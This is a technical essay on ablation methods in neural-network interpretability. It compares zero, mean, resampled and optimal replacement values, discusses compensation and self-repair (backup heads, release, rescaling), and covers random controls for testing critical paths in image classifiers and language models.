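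Gao and colleagues studied a circuit in a trained network that closes a string with the right quotation mark. One attention channel in this circuit has nearly the same value whatever the text. Holding the channel at a constant raised the model's loss on general Python code by 0.000026 per token (a word or piece of a word). Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, almost six times as much. Most of the increase from setting it to zero therefore came from removing a constant that carries no information about the text.

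Mean ablation has a weakness of its own, which is that the mean depends on whose activations go into it. Suppose a unit has h = 5 on every image of class A and h = 0 on images of nine other classes, and the scores are

A = h and B = 2.

Suppose a unit detects class A perfectly, with an output of 5 on every image of A and 0 on images of the other nine classes. On an image of A, the network scores A at 5 and B at 2. Replacing the unit's output with its mean over class A leaves it at 5, so the unit appears unnecessary. Replacing it with the mean over equal numbers of images from all ten classes lowers it to 0.5, and the prediction changes to B. The first test misses the unit's role because its reference images all belong to the class that the unit detects.

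More generally, if a share p of the reference images belongs to class A, the mean is 5p, and the removal test passes only if 5p is less than 2. The unit therefore counts as necessary only when class A makes up less than 40 per cent of the reference set, even though changing that share doesn't change the unit or the image.

Mean ablation deletes whatever varies within the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so what it deletes can be quite different from one paper to another. In the test with Mary and John, all the reference prompts had the same sentence structure, so the averages still indicated that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides on a name, and mean ablation to anyone who wants only the choice between names. Gao and colleagues use averages over their general training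 data, which retain much less about any one task.

### Why ReLU networks are a special case

Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoided zero as a replacement value because they considered it an arbitrary point for the components of a language model. Khakzar and colleagues hold that an inactive unit in a ReLU network marks an absent feature. If so, zero isn't arbitrary there, because setting a unit to zero gives the later layers the same input from that unit as a missing feature would. Khakzar and colleagues don't extend the argument to pixels, since a pixel value of zero is black, and a black patch may itself be a feature.

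Another reason to prefer zero in these networks is that zero ablation leaves an off-path unit unchanged if it is silent on the image. Mean ablation switches such a unit on if it is active on even one reference image, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the unit's average is therefore positive. The unit with h = 5 on one class in ten gets 0.5 on all images, including the nine tenths on which its true value is 0.

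Replacing off-path units with their means can change the activation pattern further along the path. Suppose a kept unit computes ReLU(1 − 4u), where u is an off-path unit that outputs 0 on a given image and has a mean activation of 0.5. The intact network and zero ablation both give ReLU(1) = 1, but mean ablation gives ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, which silences a unit on the path. If the keep-only test then failed, the mean replacement would have caused the failure.

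The argument for zero is weaker when many units are active. Imagine a layer with 500 units, 50 for each of ten classes, that have the value 5 on their own class and 0 otherwise. On any image, 50 units are active and the activations total 250. Setting every unit to its mean of 0.5 keeps the total at 250 but spreads it evenly across the units, which no real image does. Setting every unit to zero makes the total 0, which no real image does either. A later unit that responds to the total will behave normally under the mean and abnormally under zero, while one that responds to a few strong activations may behave more normally under zero. Zeroing active units can also make silent ones active, as the pruning experiments showed.

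Zero is therefore easiest to defend for units that are usually off. It is a poor choice for the unit with h = 11 and a mean of 10, because that unit may be positive on every image in the dataset, in which case the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. In convolutional networks, each channel has a grid of values, so the mean can be taken separately at each position or once over the whole grid. Separate means preserve the typical layout of a photograph, whereas a single mean puts the same weak activation at every position.

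A third option is to freeze each off-path unit at its own value on the image, as Khakzar and colleagues do when they use a path to explain a prediction. Every layer then receives the same inputs as before, so the activation pattern doesn't change and neither of the problems above can arise. But the prediction also stays the same whichever path is kept, even an empty one. Freezing the path's own units in a removal test cannot change the prediction either.

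Freezing the off-path units can become a test of the path if the experimenter changes the image. Suppose the off-path units keep their values from a photograph of a dog while the path processes a photograph of a cat. If the network outputs "cat", the path carries enough of the difference between the two photographs to determine the classification. This is the same as copying the off-path activations from another input.

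### Resampled and optimal values

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, so the replacement is always a value the unit really produces. If the experimenter copies all the off-path units from the same input, the values are also consistent with one another. However, the copied values carry information specific to the input they came from.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, either by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. A good replacement value should minimize the second kind of damage.

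They first require that the replacement value be independent of the input. Zero, the mean and a resampled value all satisfy this. Adding random noise to the activation does not, because part of the original signal gets through. Among the values that qualify, they choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises E[L(f(X; h ← a), f(X))],

where X is an input drawn from the reference set, f(X) is the intact model's output, f(X; h ← a) is the output with the unit held at a, and L measures the difference. No other input-independent replacement can do less damage on average. A resampled value is a random choice among constants, so its expected damage is an average of the damage those constants do, and the best constant can't be worse than that average. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

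When the attention heads and other main layers of GPT-2 small were ablated one at a time on the task with Mary and John, the optimal constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero for the median component, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. If the optimal constant deletes as much information as the other replacements do, their extra damage is spoofing. For a typical component, spoofing would then account for about two thirds of the damage under the mean and almost nine tenths under zero.

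Replacing activations with the optimal constant ranked components most similarly to a more careful method, which copies activations from a version of the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation with that method was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Swapping names works well for sentences built from templates, but few tasks have prompts that can be paired this way. The copied activations also retain some information about the original prompt, because the two prompts share most of their words.

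Optimal values also depend on the reference set. If the set contains only the image under test, the optimal constant and the mean for each unit both equal the value it already has, so ablating with either is the same as freezing. If the set contains only one class, the constants can carry information about that class into the ablated network. The next table shows each kind of replacement applied to the detector of class A, with h = 5 on the image and scores A = h and B = 2. "Optimal" means the constant that most often preserves the intact network's prediction on the reference images.

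| Replacement | Value written | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | B |
| mean over class A | 5 | A |
| mean over ten classes | 0.5 | B |
| resampled from ten classes | 0 in nine draws out of ten, otherwise 5 | B in nine draws out of ten |
| optimal for class A | anything above 2 | A |
| optimal for ten classes | anything below 2 | B |
| frozen | 5 | A |

The optimal constant also limits the damage from replacing units, which makes the removal test harder for a path to pass and the keep-only test easier. If a prediction fails even though the removed units' constants were fitted to preserve it, that is good evidence that the network needed the information in those units. If a prediction survives the keep-only test, the constants fitted for thousands of off-path units may be partly responsible, much as fitting was with adjustable gates. Li and Janson find that searching with optimal ablation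 produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods, but this is an advantage only if the low loss comes from the circuits rather than the fitted constants.

### Recent results with different values

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation in an appendix, and are candid about how far it falls short. Their standard is causal scrubbing, a test that researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022. It makes two demands:

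- if an explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should not matter;
- if it calls a unit irrelevant, the behaviour should survive any value that the unit takes on ordinary data.

Their circuits meet the first demand on some tasks but not all. Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second demand, because it tries only one value while causal scrubbing tries the whole range. In early experiments, they found the second demand much harder to satisfy, even on its own. They conclude that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

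They argue that errors from using the mean should make circuits look worse than they are, and rarely better, because writing an unusual combination of values into a model ought to harm its performance much more often than help it. They also point to the damage from removing the circuits, which makes it less likely that the averages had hidden something important.

The first argument would be convincing if the ablated units were chosen at random. But they are chosen by a search for low loss, which is likely to find some helpful combinations of values even if these are few and unusual. The removal result is a better answer, though a circuit can still be misleading about how its units work even when removing them does harm.

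Their case against copying activations within pairs of prompts is stronger. In one task, the model has to remember whether a Python variable holds a string or a set. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them leaves the name in place. The resulting circuit omits the units that carry the name to the end of the text, although the model can't do the task without them. Copying within pairs made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. The mean over class A has the same problem, because its reference inputs also share something that the path should have had to supply.

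In a replication with models trained on simple stories, zero gave much smaller circuits than the mean at the same loss in all but one comparison. Choosing a pronoun to match a name needed around 10 units with zero and would have needed about 100 with the mean. But the circuits found with zero turned out to behave differently from the model, and in hindsight, according to the replication, the mean might have given more faithful ones.

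This appears to conflict with the finding that zero does the most damage to GPT-2. One possible reason is that the architecture used by Gao and colleagues, which the replication followed closely, makes zero an ordinary value, as it is in a ReLU network. Only about a quarter of the activations in their models are nonzero at any time. The other possible reason is that a search can pick sets of units whose harmful effects cancel, whereas Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single components. Either way, it would be unsafe to call zero the stricter choice in general.

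The choice of replacement value matters less in some comparisons. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) split one weight matrix in GPT-2 small into two sparse matrices and used the channels between them as units. They ranked the units once, then ran both tests on four tasks, first with the mean and then with zero. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those of rival methods under both values. Under zero ablation, a circuit that preserved the model's full preference for the right answer on a year-comparison task needed 12,303 connections, compared with 184,320 for a rival method that trains a replacement for the matrix.

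The figure of 12,303 comes from a sparser variant that reproduces the original model slightly less well than the rival does, so the comparison is not quite even. The test also left everything outside one matrix intact, so an unusual replacement value had few opportunities to disturb the rest of the model. Finally, the result concerns the ranking of several methods, and a method can rank first under both replacement values even if many of its individual circuits pass with one and fail with the other.

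Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a circuit on which the verdict does reverse. The circuit contains 256 of the 364 components of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and is supposed to explain why the model refuses harmful requests. It scores 1 if it refuses a harmful request as strongly as the intact model does, and 0 if it refuses that request no more strongly than the intact model refuses a harmless one.

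The "soft" test ran the model on a harmful request and overwrote every connection outside the circuit with its activation from a matched harmless request. The circuit scored 0.85. The "hard" test set every component outside the circuit to zero, and the score fell to −2.61, which means that the circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the intact model does with harmless ones. An experimenter who ran only the hard test would conclude that the circuit does the opposite of what it should, although it looks nearly sufficient in the soft test.

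Besides using different replacement values, the soft test overwrites connections while the hard test overwrites whole components. The result also comes from a single run. But the two tests disagree elsewhere in the same work. Seth and colleagues extracted circuits for the task with Mary and John from six models, and all six scored at least 0.91 on the soft test. On the hard test they ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2. The choice of test can also change which search method scores best. On GPT-2 small, one method beat another by 1.00 to 0.89 on the soft test but lost by 0.22 to 1.00 on the hard test.

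The soft test gives the components outside the circuit their activations from a normal run on a similar request. A high score means the circuit accounts for the difference between a harmful and a harmless request. The hard test measures whether the circuit works without the other 108 components. A circuit could well score high on the soft test and low on the hard test, and only the high soft test score is needed to explain why the model refused one request and not the other.

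### What would settle the choice for image classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from language models, whose components rarely output zero as ReLU units do. For image classifiers, a useful experiment would run both tests on a fixed set of paths with several replacement values: zero, a mean over equal numbers of images from every class, activations copied from images of other classes, and constants optimised on a balanced training set. This would show which paths' results depend on the replacement value. The paths should come from a scoring method that performs no ablation, since a search that used zero ablation would bias the comparison towards zero.

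When replacement values give different results, recording the activations of the kept units with and without the replacement could help to choose between them. The better value leaves more of these units on or off as they were on the same image, and with similar strengths. Freezing would win automatically, so the comparison should include only values that don't depend on the image. The best value might differ from layer to layer. If the argument of Khakzar and colleagues is right, zero should do best where most units are usually silent, and the mean where units are active on nearly every image.

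A network with a known path would provide a more direct check. Researchers could build or train a small classifier in which only certain channels carry the evidence for a class, then check which replacement values make the two tests identify those channels. As the compiled transformer shows, they would first have to decide whether a channel that supplies the same constant on every image counts as part of the path. If the path is meant to explain why the network predicted one class over the others, such a channel doesn't belong in it. The reference images would also have to include the other classes, because an average over cat photographs alone can't show which units distinguish cats from other classes.

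## Compensation by the rest of the network

A removal test shows what a path contributed only if the remaining units behave as they did before the removal, and often they don't. If their changes offset the loss, the prediction stays the same and a path that mattered looks unnecessary. In a keep-only test, the experimenter overwrites the off-path units, so they can't respond. But overwriting them can change what the path's own units compute, which can make a path that contributes nothing in the intact network look sufficient.

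The two-unit example shows how this affects the removal test. In that network, p = 4 and q = ReLU(3 − p). Class A scores p + q, and class B always scores 2.5. The replacement value is zero.

| Run | p | q | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact network | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| only p kept | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| p removed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| p and q removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | B |
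| p removed, q frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | B |

In the intact network, p produces all of A's score. Removing p still leaves A ahead, because q rises from 0 to 3. The path {p} therefore passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test. A redundant route would produce the same pattern, but no second route was active on this input. The larger path {p, q} passes both tests, even though q was inactive in the intact network. Only the last run, which is not part of either standard test, shows that the original prediction depended on p alone.

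### Total and direct effects

Whether q can respond makes the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 0 after p is gone. This difference measures the compensation. If Y is the score of interest, then

- total effect of p = Y in the intact network − Y with p removed and all other units recomputed;
- direct effect of p = Y in the intact network − Y with p removed and all other units frozen at their intact values;
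- compensation = direct effect − total effect.

For score A, the total effect is 4 − 3 = 1, the direct effect is 4 − 0 = 4, and the compensation is 3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the two kinds of effect from causal inference in a language model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the difference between these effects for single attention heads and called it self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

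The difference can also be negative. If other units depended on p to support A, removing p would weaken their support too, and the total effect would exceed the direct one. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. A real network can have breakage in some units and compensation in others, and the difference measures only their net effect.

The measure suits transformers because each layer adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its scores, so every layer can affect the scores directly. In VGG-16, a channel in an early layer affects the scores only through later layers, so freezing all the other units makes its direct effect zero. The formula then gives the negative of the total effect, which doesn't measure compensation.

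### Redundancy, release and rescaling

A prediction can survive a removal because of redundancy, meaning that a second route was already active. Suppose that q equals 3 whatever p does. The intact network then gives A a score of 7, and removing p lowers it to 3. The final scores, 3 and 2.5, are the same as in the original example, but here no other unit has changed. The total and direct effects are both 4, so the compensation is zero. Redundancy affects the removal test in the same way as compensation, but one can find it by examining the intact network.

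In release, another unit changes because the removed unit no longer acts on it. The silent unit q switches on once p stops inhibiting it. Release can also involve a unit that was already active. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a score and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.3x, because the later component then no longer subtracts 0.7x.

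These two forms of release affect gradient-based path scores differently. At p = 4, a small change in p leaves q off, so activation times gradient gives p a score of 4, which is its direct effect. In the subtraction example, the gradient already includes the opposing component, so the first component's score is 0.3x, its total effect. A path chosen by such scores is therefore more likely to contain units whose removal would switch on a silent backup than units with a strong active opponent.

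The third mechanism is rescaling by a normalisation layer, which divides a set of activations by their overall size. If two activations are 3 and 4, their size (the square root of the sum of squares) is 5, and the layer outputs 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the first to zero reduces the size to 4, so the second output rises to 1. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

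change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect,

where S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation. Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 1 and S/S′ is 1.05. The change is then 0.5 − 1.05 = −0.55, so rescaling has restored nearly half of the loss.

Rescaling at the end of the network multiplies all the scores by the same factor, apart from added constants, so it can make a graded result look better without changing which class has the highest score. Normalisation earlier in the network can change the prediction, because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the enlarged activations.

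Most of the convolutional networks in the path literature offer little opportunity for rescaling. Residual networks use batch norm, which computes

g · (a − μ)/σ + b

for each activation a. At test time, all four constants are fixed, with μ and σ taken from the training data, so ablating one channel doesn't enlarge the others. (If the experimenter left the network in training mode, batch norm would recompute μ and σ from the current batch.) The original VGG-16 has no normalisation layers. The original AlexNet does have layers that divide each activation by an amount that depends on neighbouring channels, so removing one channel can strengthen its neighbours, but many later versions omit these layers. Redundancy and release can occur in all of these networks. Vision transformers allow rescaling as well, because they use layer norm, which recomputes its scale on every input.

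### Deleting parts of image classifiers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested what happens when a trained image classifier loses entire layers. Their main network had 110 layers, arranged in 54 blocks, and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Each block adds its output to its input:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

A residual block adds its output fᵢ to its input, which a shortcut carries forward, so the block can be deleted by dropping fᵢ and passing the input on unchanged. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, deleting any single block had no noticeable effect on performance, except for the blocks that reduce the resolution, where the effect was modest. Residual networks trained on ImageNet gave similar results. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no shortcuts, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance.

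Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting routes. Information can pass through each block of a residual network or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one block leaves half of them. When ten of the 54 blocks were deleted, 2⁴⁴ routes remained and the error rate was around 20 per cent. In the VGG network, every route passes through every layer.

This looks like redundancy, but the experiments measured only the network's performance, so they don't rule out release. Later blocks may have responded to the missing contribution. Rescaling is unlikely because the blocks use batch norm.

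The collapse of the VGG network doesn't show that its individual units are indispensable, because layers without shortcuts can tolerate a good deal of damage, at least near the top of the network. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) damaged AlexNet one layer at a time by removing randomly chosen connections or channels. Top-5 accuracy, originally 79.1 per cent, stayed at or above 70.8 per cent when they removed half the connections into any one of the top three convolutional layers. It fell to 26.9 per cent when they did the same to the first layer.

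Removing whole channels did more harm than removing the same share of connections. In the second to fifth convolutional layers, accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of removed channels grew. If the remaining channels had compensated strongly, accuracy might have fallen little at first and then dropped suddenly. This suggests that many channels make a contribution of their own, although averaging over thousands of images could hide sudden drops on individual images.

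A more recent experiment, reported in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026), comes closer to measuring compensation. It tested three image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Removing a single block by mean ablation lowered accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block losses.

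For comparison, Kousar and Zia applied changes of the same size as the ablations, but with the channels shuffled. The shuffled changes did almost as much damage as the real ablations on single blocks, but the damage compounded far less when they were applied to all blocks of one type. Kousar and Zia conclude that the compensation depends on what the blocks compute.

Redundancy could explain this result without any block changing in response to another's removal. Suppose the correct class leads by 6, with two blocks each adding 4 to this lead and the rest of the network subtracting 2. Removing either block leaves a lead of 2, so the network still classifies the input correctly, but removing both brings the lead to −2 and causes an error. Shuffled changes may not both reduce the correct class's lead, so they could compound less. Distinguishing compensation from redundancy would require recording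 how the remaining blocks' outputs change, or freezing those outputs.

### Backup heads and self-repair in language models

In the language model circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5 per cent. They then looked for heads that directly affected the damaged model's output and found eight backup heads. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John", the wrong answer.

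Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact network reduced the gap by a further 0.57, which would bring it to about 1.7. The backups' response therefore helps preserve the prediction, but about two thirds of the original gap remains without it, so other heads must also contribute, through redundancy or their own compensation.

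Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout switches off random units during training, which could teach a model to work around missing parts. McGrath and colleagues showed that compensation doesn't require dropout by studying Chinchilla 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of each layer in turn with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

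After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later layers of neurons normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the layers of neurons rather than from another attention layer.

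Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that helped most made up for at least 10 per cent of the removed head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts, so the backups found on one set of inputs may not be the ones that compensate on another.

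They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their original activation to the one on a matching statement with the opposite answer. For each later unit, they fitted a line

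E(λ) = own + γ · λ,

where E is the unit's contribution to the verdict and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. The dose λ is 1 at the core's original activation and −1 at the opposite one. A negative slope γ means that the unit helps more as the core's signal weakens.

Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model, rather than recruiting idle backups. In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had negative slopes.

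This would make compensation more predictable, but not in every case. The unit q stays at zero until p falls below 3, so it doesn't follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and selected units whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ for other tasks and units. A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer overall. The eight backup heads, for example, already contributed 0.57 towards the right name before anyone removed the name movers.

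Independent evidence suggests that layers oppose one another even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers in seven families of language models. In five families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The effect was absent in GPT-2, where the best-known backup heads were found, so it cannot be the only source of compensation. It may also be less relevant to image classifiers, since Patrawala and colleagues cite work on vision transformers in which the layers' contributions pointed in similar directions.

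Two other studies suggest that the amount of self-repair depends on the component and the training. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among the attention scores in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. These scores determine how much each word draws on the others, so a head-level ablation could miss the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover head while GPT-2 small was trained further on sentences of the Mary and John type. The self-repair of that head grew steadily, then changed abruptly.

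### Freezing the normalisation

Rushing and Nanda isolated rescaling by removing a head and freezing everything after it except the scale of the final normalisation layer. Rescaling offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as a rough indication. Rescaling also depended on what replaced the head's output. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, zero ablation always reduced the overall size of the activations, so normalisation enlarged what remained. Substituting the head's output from other text reduced the overall size on 91 per cent of those tokens.

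Two of the 2026 studies found that rescaling played a smaller part. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation, the known backup heads kept about 80 per cent of the increase in their importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined to rescaling. They moved activations towards the values they take on another prompt, which doesn't necessarily make the total smaller, so their low figure doesn't contradict the higher one for removed heads.

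Rescaling can also distort the search for a circuit, because it lets a few units make up for the missing ones. In the replication of weight-sparse models on simple stories, imposing the intact model's layer-norm scales on the pruned model made the circuits needed to reach a given loss much larger.

Freezing the scales had mixed effects on generalisation. Circuits from the larger model did better on sentences in which both names had the same gender, but circuits from a smaller model did worse. This difference may partly reflect luck in the search settings. The larger circuits show that the search had relied on rescaling, but the mixed results suggest that preventing rescaling doesn't make a circuit faithful.

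### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Freezing the other units prevents them from compensating, but it can weaken the removal test. Suppose a path runs through every layer of a plain convolutional network, and the experimenter sets the path units to zero and freezes all other units at their values from the intact network. Each layer's activations are then fixed regardless of what happens in the layers below, so the prediction depends only on which units the path contains in the last ablated layer. A path with the wrong units in every earlier layer could still pass.

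For ReLU networks, a less drastic option is to hold only the silent units at zero and recompute the rest. In a convolutional channel, this would apply separately to each position in the grid. This method corrects both errors in the two-unit example. Removing p now changes the prediction to B, and keeping only q leaves A with a score of zero, so {q} no longer passes the keep-only test. The method doesn't prevent active units from changing, and it would disable real backups along with accidental ones. It works best alongside the ordinary tests, to show which of their results depend on newly active units.

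Another remedy is to find the backups and remove them together with the path. Gong and colleagues rank each unit by how much its importance grows after the path has gone:

growth = size of the effect of removing the unit from the damaged network − size of the effect of removing it from the intact network.

If size means the change in score A, q's growth is 3 − 0 = 3. They prove that no measurement of single units in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. In the circuit for Mary and John, their ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model.

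The method works less well when the backups are not already known. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four types of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Removing more units also changes what the test can show. If the prediction fails only after both p and q are removed, the network needed at least one of them, but the result doesn't show which of them it used.

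Partial ablation provides some of this missing information. If the experimenter multiplies p by a factor m, score A becomes

4m + ReLU(3 − 4m),

which equals 4m as long as m is at least ¾, and 3 below that. As p weakens slightly, A falls at the rate that its direct effect predicts, and the score stops falling only when q switches on. Small reductions therefore reveal the importance of p, which complete removal hides. They would be less useful against an active opponent that changes in proportion to p, because it offsets small reductions and large ones equally.

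In this example, the wrong path passes even the stricter keep-only test, in which an adversary chooses how far to ablate the off-path units. If the path is {q}, the adversary can set p anywhere between 0 and 4, but score A never falls below 3 and B stays at 2.5. The path passes although q was silent in the intact network. Robustness to partial ablation shows that the prediction is secure, but a backup can make it secure without having produced it originally.

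### Whether a backup belongs in the path

One could object that a description that omits a real backup is incomplete, because the backup is part of how the network reliably produces its answer. Wang and colleagues give some support to this view. They require a circuit to respond to further damage as the whole model does, so it must include every redundant route. A simpler circuit, without the backups or the heads that lower the right name's score, did about as well as their full circuit in the keep-only test, but it responded much less like the model when they removed groups of heads.

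The reply is convincing if the purpose is to predict what the network will do after someone edits or damages it. Anyone who wants to delete a behaviour needs to know about its backups. But a critical path is supposed to explain a particular decision, and a unit that was inactive at the time did not help produce it. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the original component or the compensating one is responsible for the output. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which are meant to identify what caused a particular event when a backup was available, may help answer this.

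Ordinary inputs can help distinguish a real backup from an artifact of the ablation. If q is a second detector for class A, there should be natural images of A on which p is weak and q supports the right answer. If q is active mainly on other classes, its contribution after p is removed is probably accidental. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in more general text, which suggests that these heads have a real function. But the researchers also warn that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, so some apparent self-repair may have no function at all.

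For a single image, listing the backups separately from the path would therefore be clearer. There is a stronger case for including them in a class path, because a unit that is inactive on one cat picture may produce the answer on another. The backup heads are an intermediate case, since they already contributed modestly on the prompts that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Compensation in extracted image-classifier paths

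No one appears to have measured compensation for extracted paths in image classifiers. The deletion experiments removed whole blocks or random channels. Khakzar and colleagues came closest by counting the originally silent units that became part of pruned VGG-16 paths. They showed that release can occur in a convolutional network, but did not measure how much of a class score the released units supplied or how many predictions would have failed without them.

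When Xie and colleagues removed the full paths from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, every prediction changed, so any compensation was too weak to preserve even one. Compensation may have had more effect when they removed only part of a path. Redundancy, release or both could explain why no single fifth of a SADL-2 path was necessary for most images. Some SADL-1 images regained their class when more of the path was removed, which could be due to release or to the loss of units that supported a rival class.

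Researchers could measure this compensation directly by repeating both tests on each path with the originally silent units held at zero, then comparing the predictions and the gaps between classes with those from the ordinary runs. If a path passes the removal test only when those units are held at zero, newly active units compensated for its removal in the ordinary run. If it passes the keep-only test only when they are free to activate, its apparent sufficiency depends on units that the intact network did not use on that image.

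## Path size, random controls and rival paths

Compensation can make an important path look dispensable, but an arbitrary set of units can also look decisive if it is large enough. As a path grows, the keep-only test ablates fewer units and the removal test ablates more, so both tests tend to become easier to pass. There are exceptions, because an added unit may support a rival class, but the trend is strong enough for an arbitrary set of units to pass both tests.

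Suppose 100 units each add 1 to the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 40.5. Keeping any 41 units leaves A ahead, and removing any 60 puts B ahead, so every set of 60 units passes both tests. There are more than 10²⁸ such sets, and none is more critical than another.

When contributions add up like this, a path passes both tests only if its own units give A a higher score than B's and the remaining units give A a lower one, so the path must supply more than half of A's score. A random tenth of the units would supply about a tenth, so a path of that size that passes both tests must supply far more than its share. A path that takes up 60 per cent of the network may pass simply because it is large.

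In real networks, damage to one layer spreads to the layers above. A small random set will therefore seldom pass the keep-only test, but it may pass the removal test because removing it disrupts those later layers. To interpret a result, readers need to know what share of each layer the path takes up and how random sets with the same shares perform. Matching only the total number of units isn't enough, because the same loss does more harm in some layers than in others. In AlexNet, for example, Cheney and colleagues found that the first layer was far more fragile than the top ones.

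### How much harm random removal does

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed random units from three small convolutional networks, each trained on a different ten-class image dataset. They removed 10 to 50 per cent of the units in one layer at a time. The smaller amounts changed accuracy only slightly, but at 50 per cent the harm varied widely between classes. In a network that reads handwritten Japanese characters, removing half the units in the first convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and 0.4 on another. A random control therefore has to use images of the same class as the path. It also has to cover every layer that the path covers, so these single-layer results understate the harm from removing a random set of the same width.

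Zhang replaced a random tenth of the units at every location in several vision transformers with their averages. The original transformer kept 76 per cent of its accuracy. Versions with 70 per cent of their weights pruned kept about half, and versions with 90 per cent pruned kept 1 or 2 per cent. A removal test on a path of this size would be almost worthless in the most heavily pruned versions, because removing any random tenth already does nearly as much damage as possible. In the original transformer, a collapse in accuracy would be evidence that the path matters more than a random tenth of the units.

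### The chance level of the inconsistency rate

The 90 per cent derived earlier for a blinded network with ten equally common classes is a special case of a more general formula. Let p_c be the share of images that the intact network assigns to class c, and q_c the share that the ablated network assigns to it. If the two predictions are unrelated, then

chance inconsistency rate = 1 − Σ p_c · q_c.

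A damaged network that always outputs the same class changes 50 per cent of the original predictions if there are two equally common classes, and 99.9 per cent if there are 1,000. If the classes are not equally common, the rate depends on which class the network outputs. For example, if that class makes up 20 per cent of the original predictions, only 80 per cent of them change.

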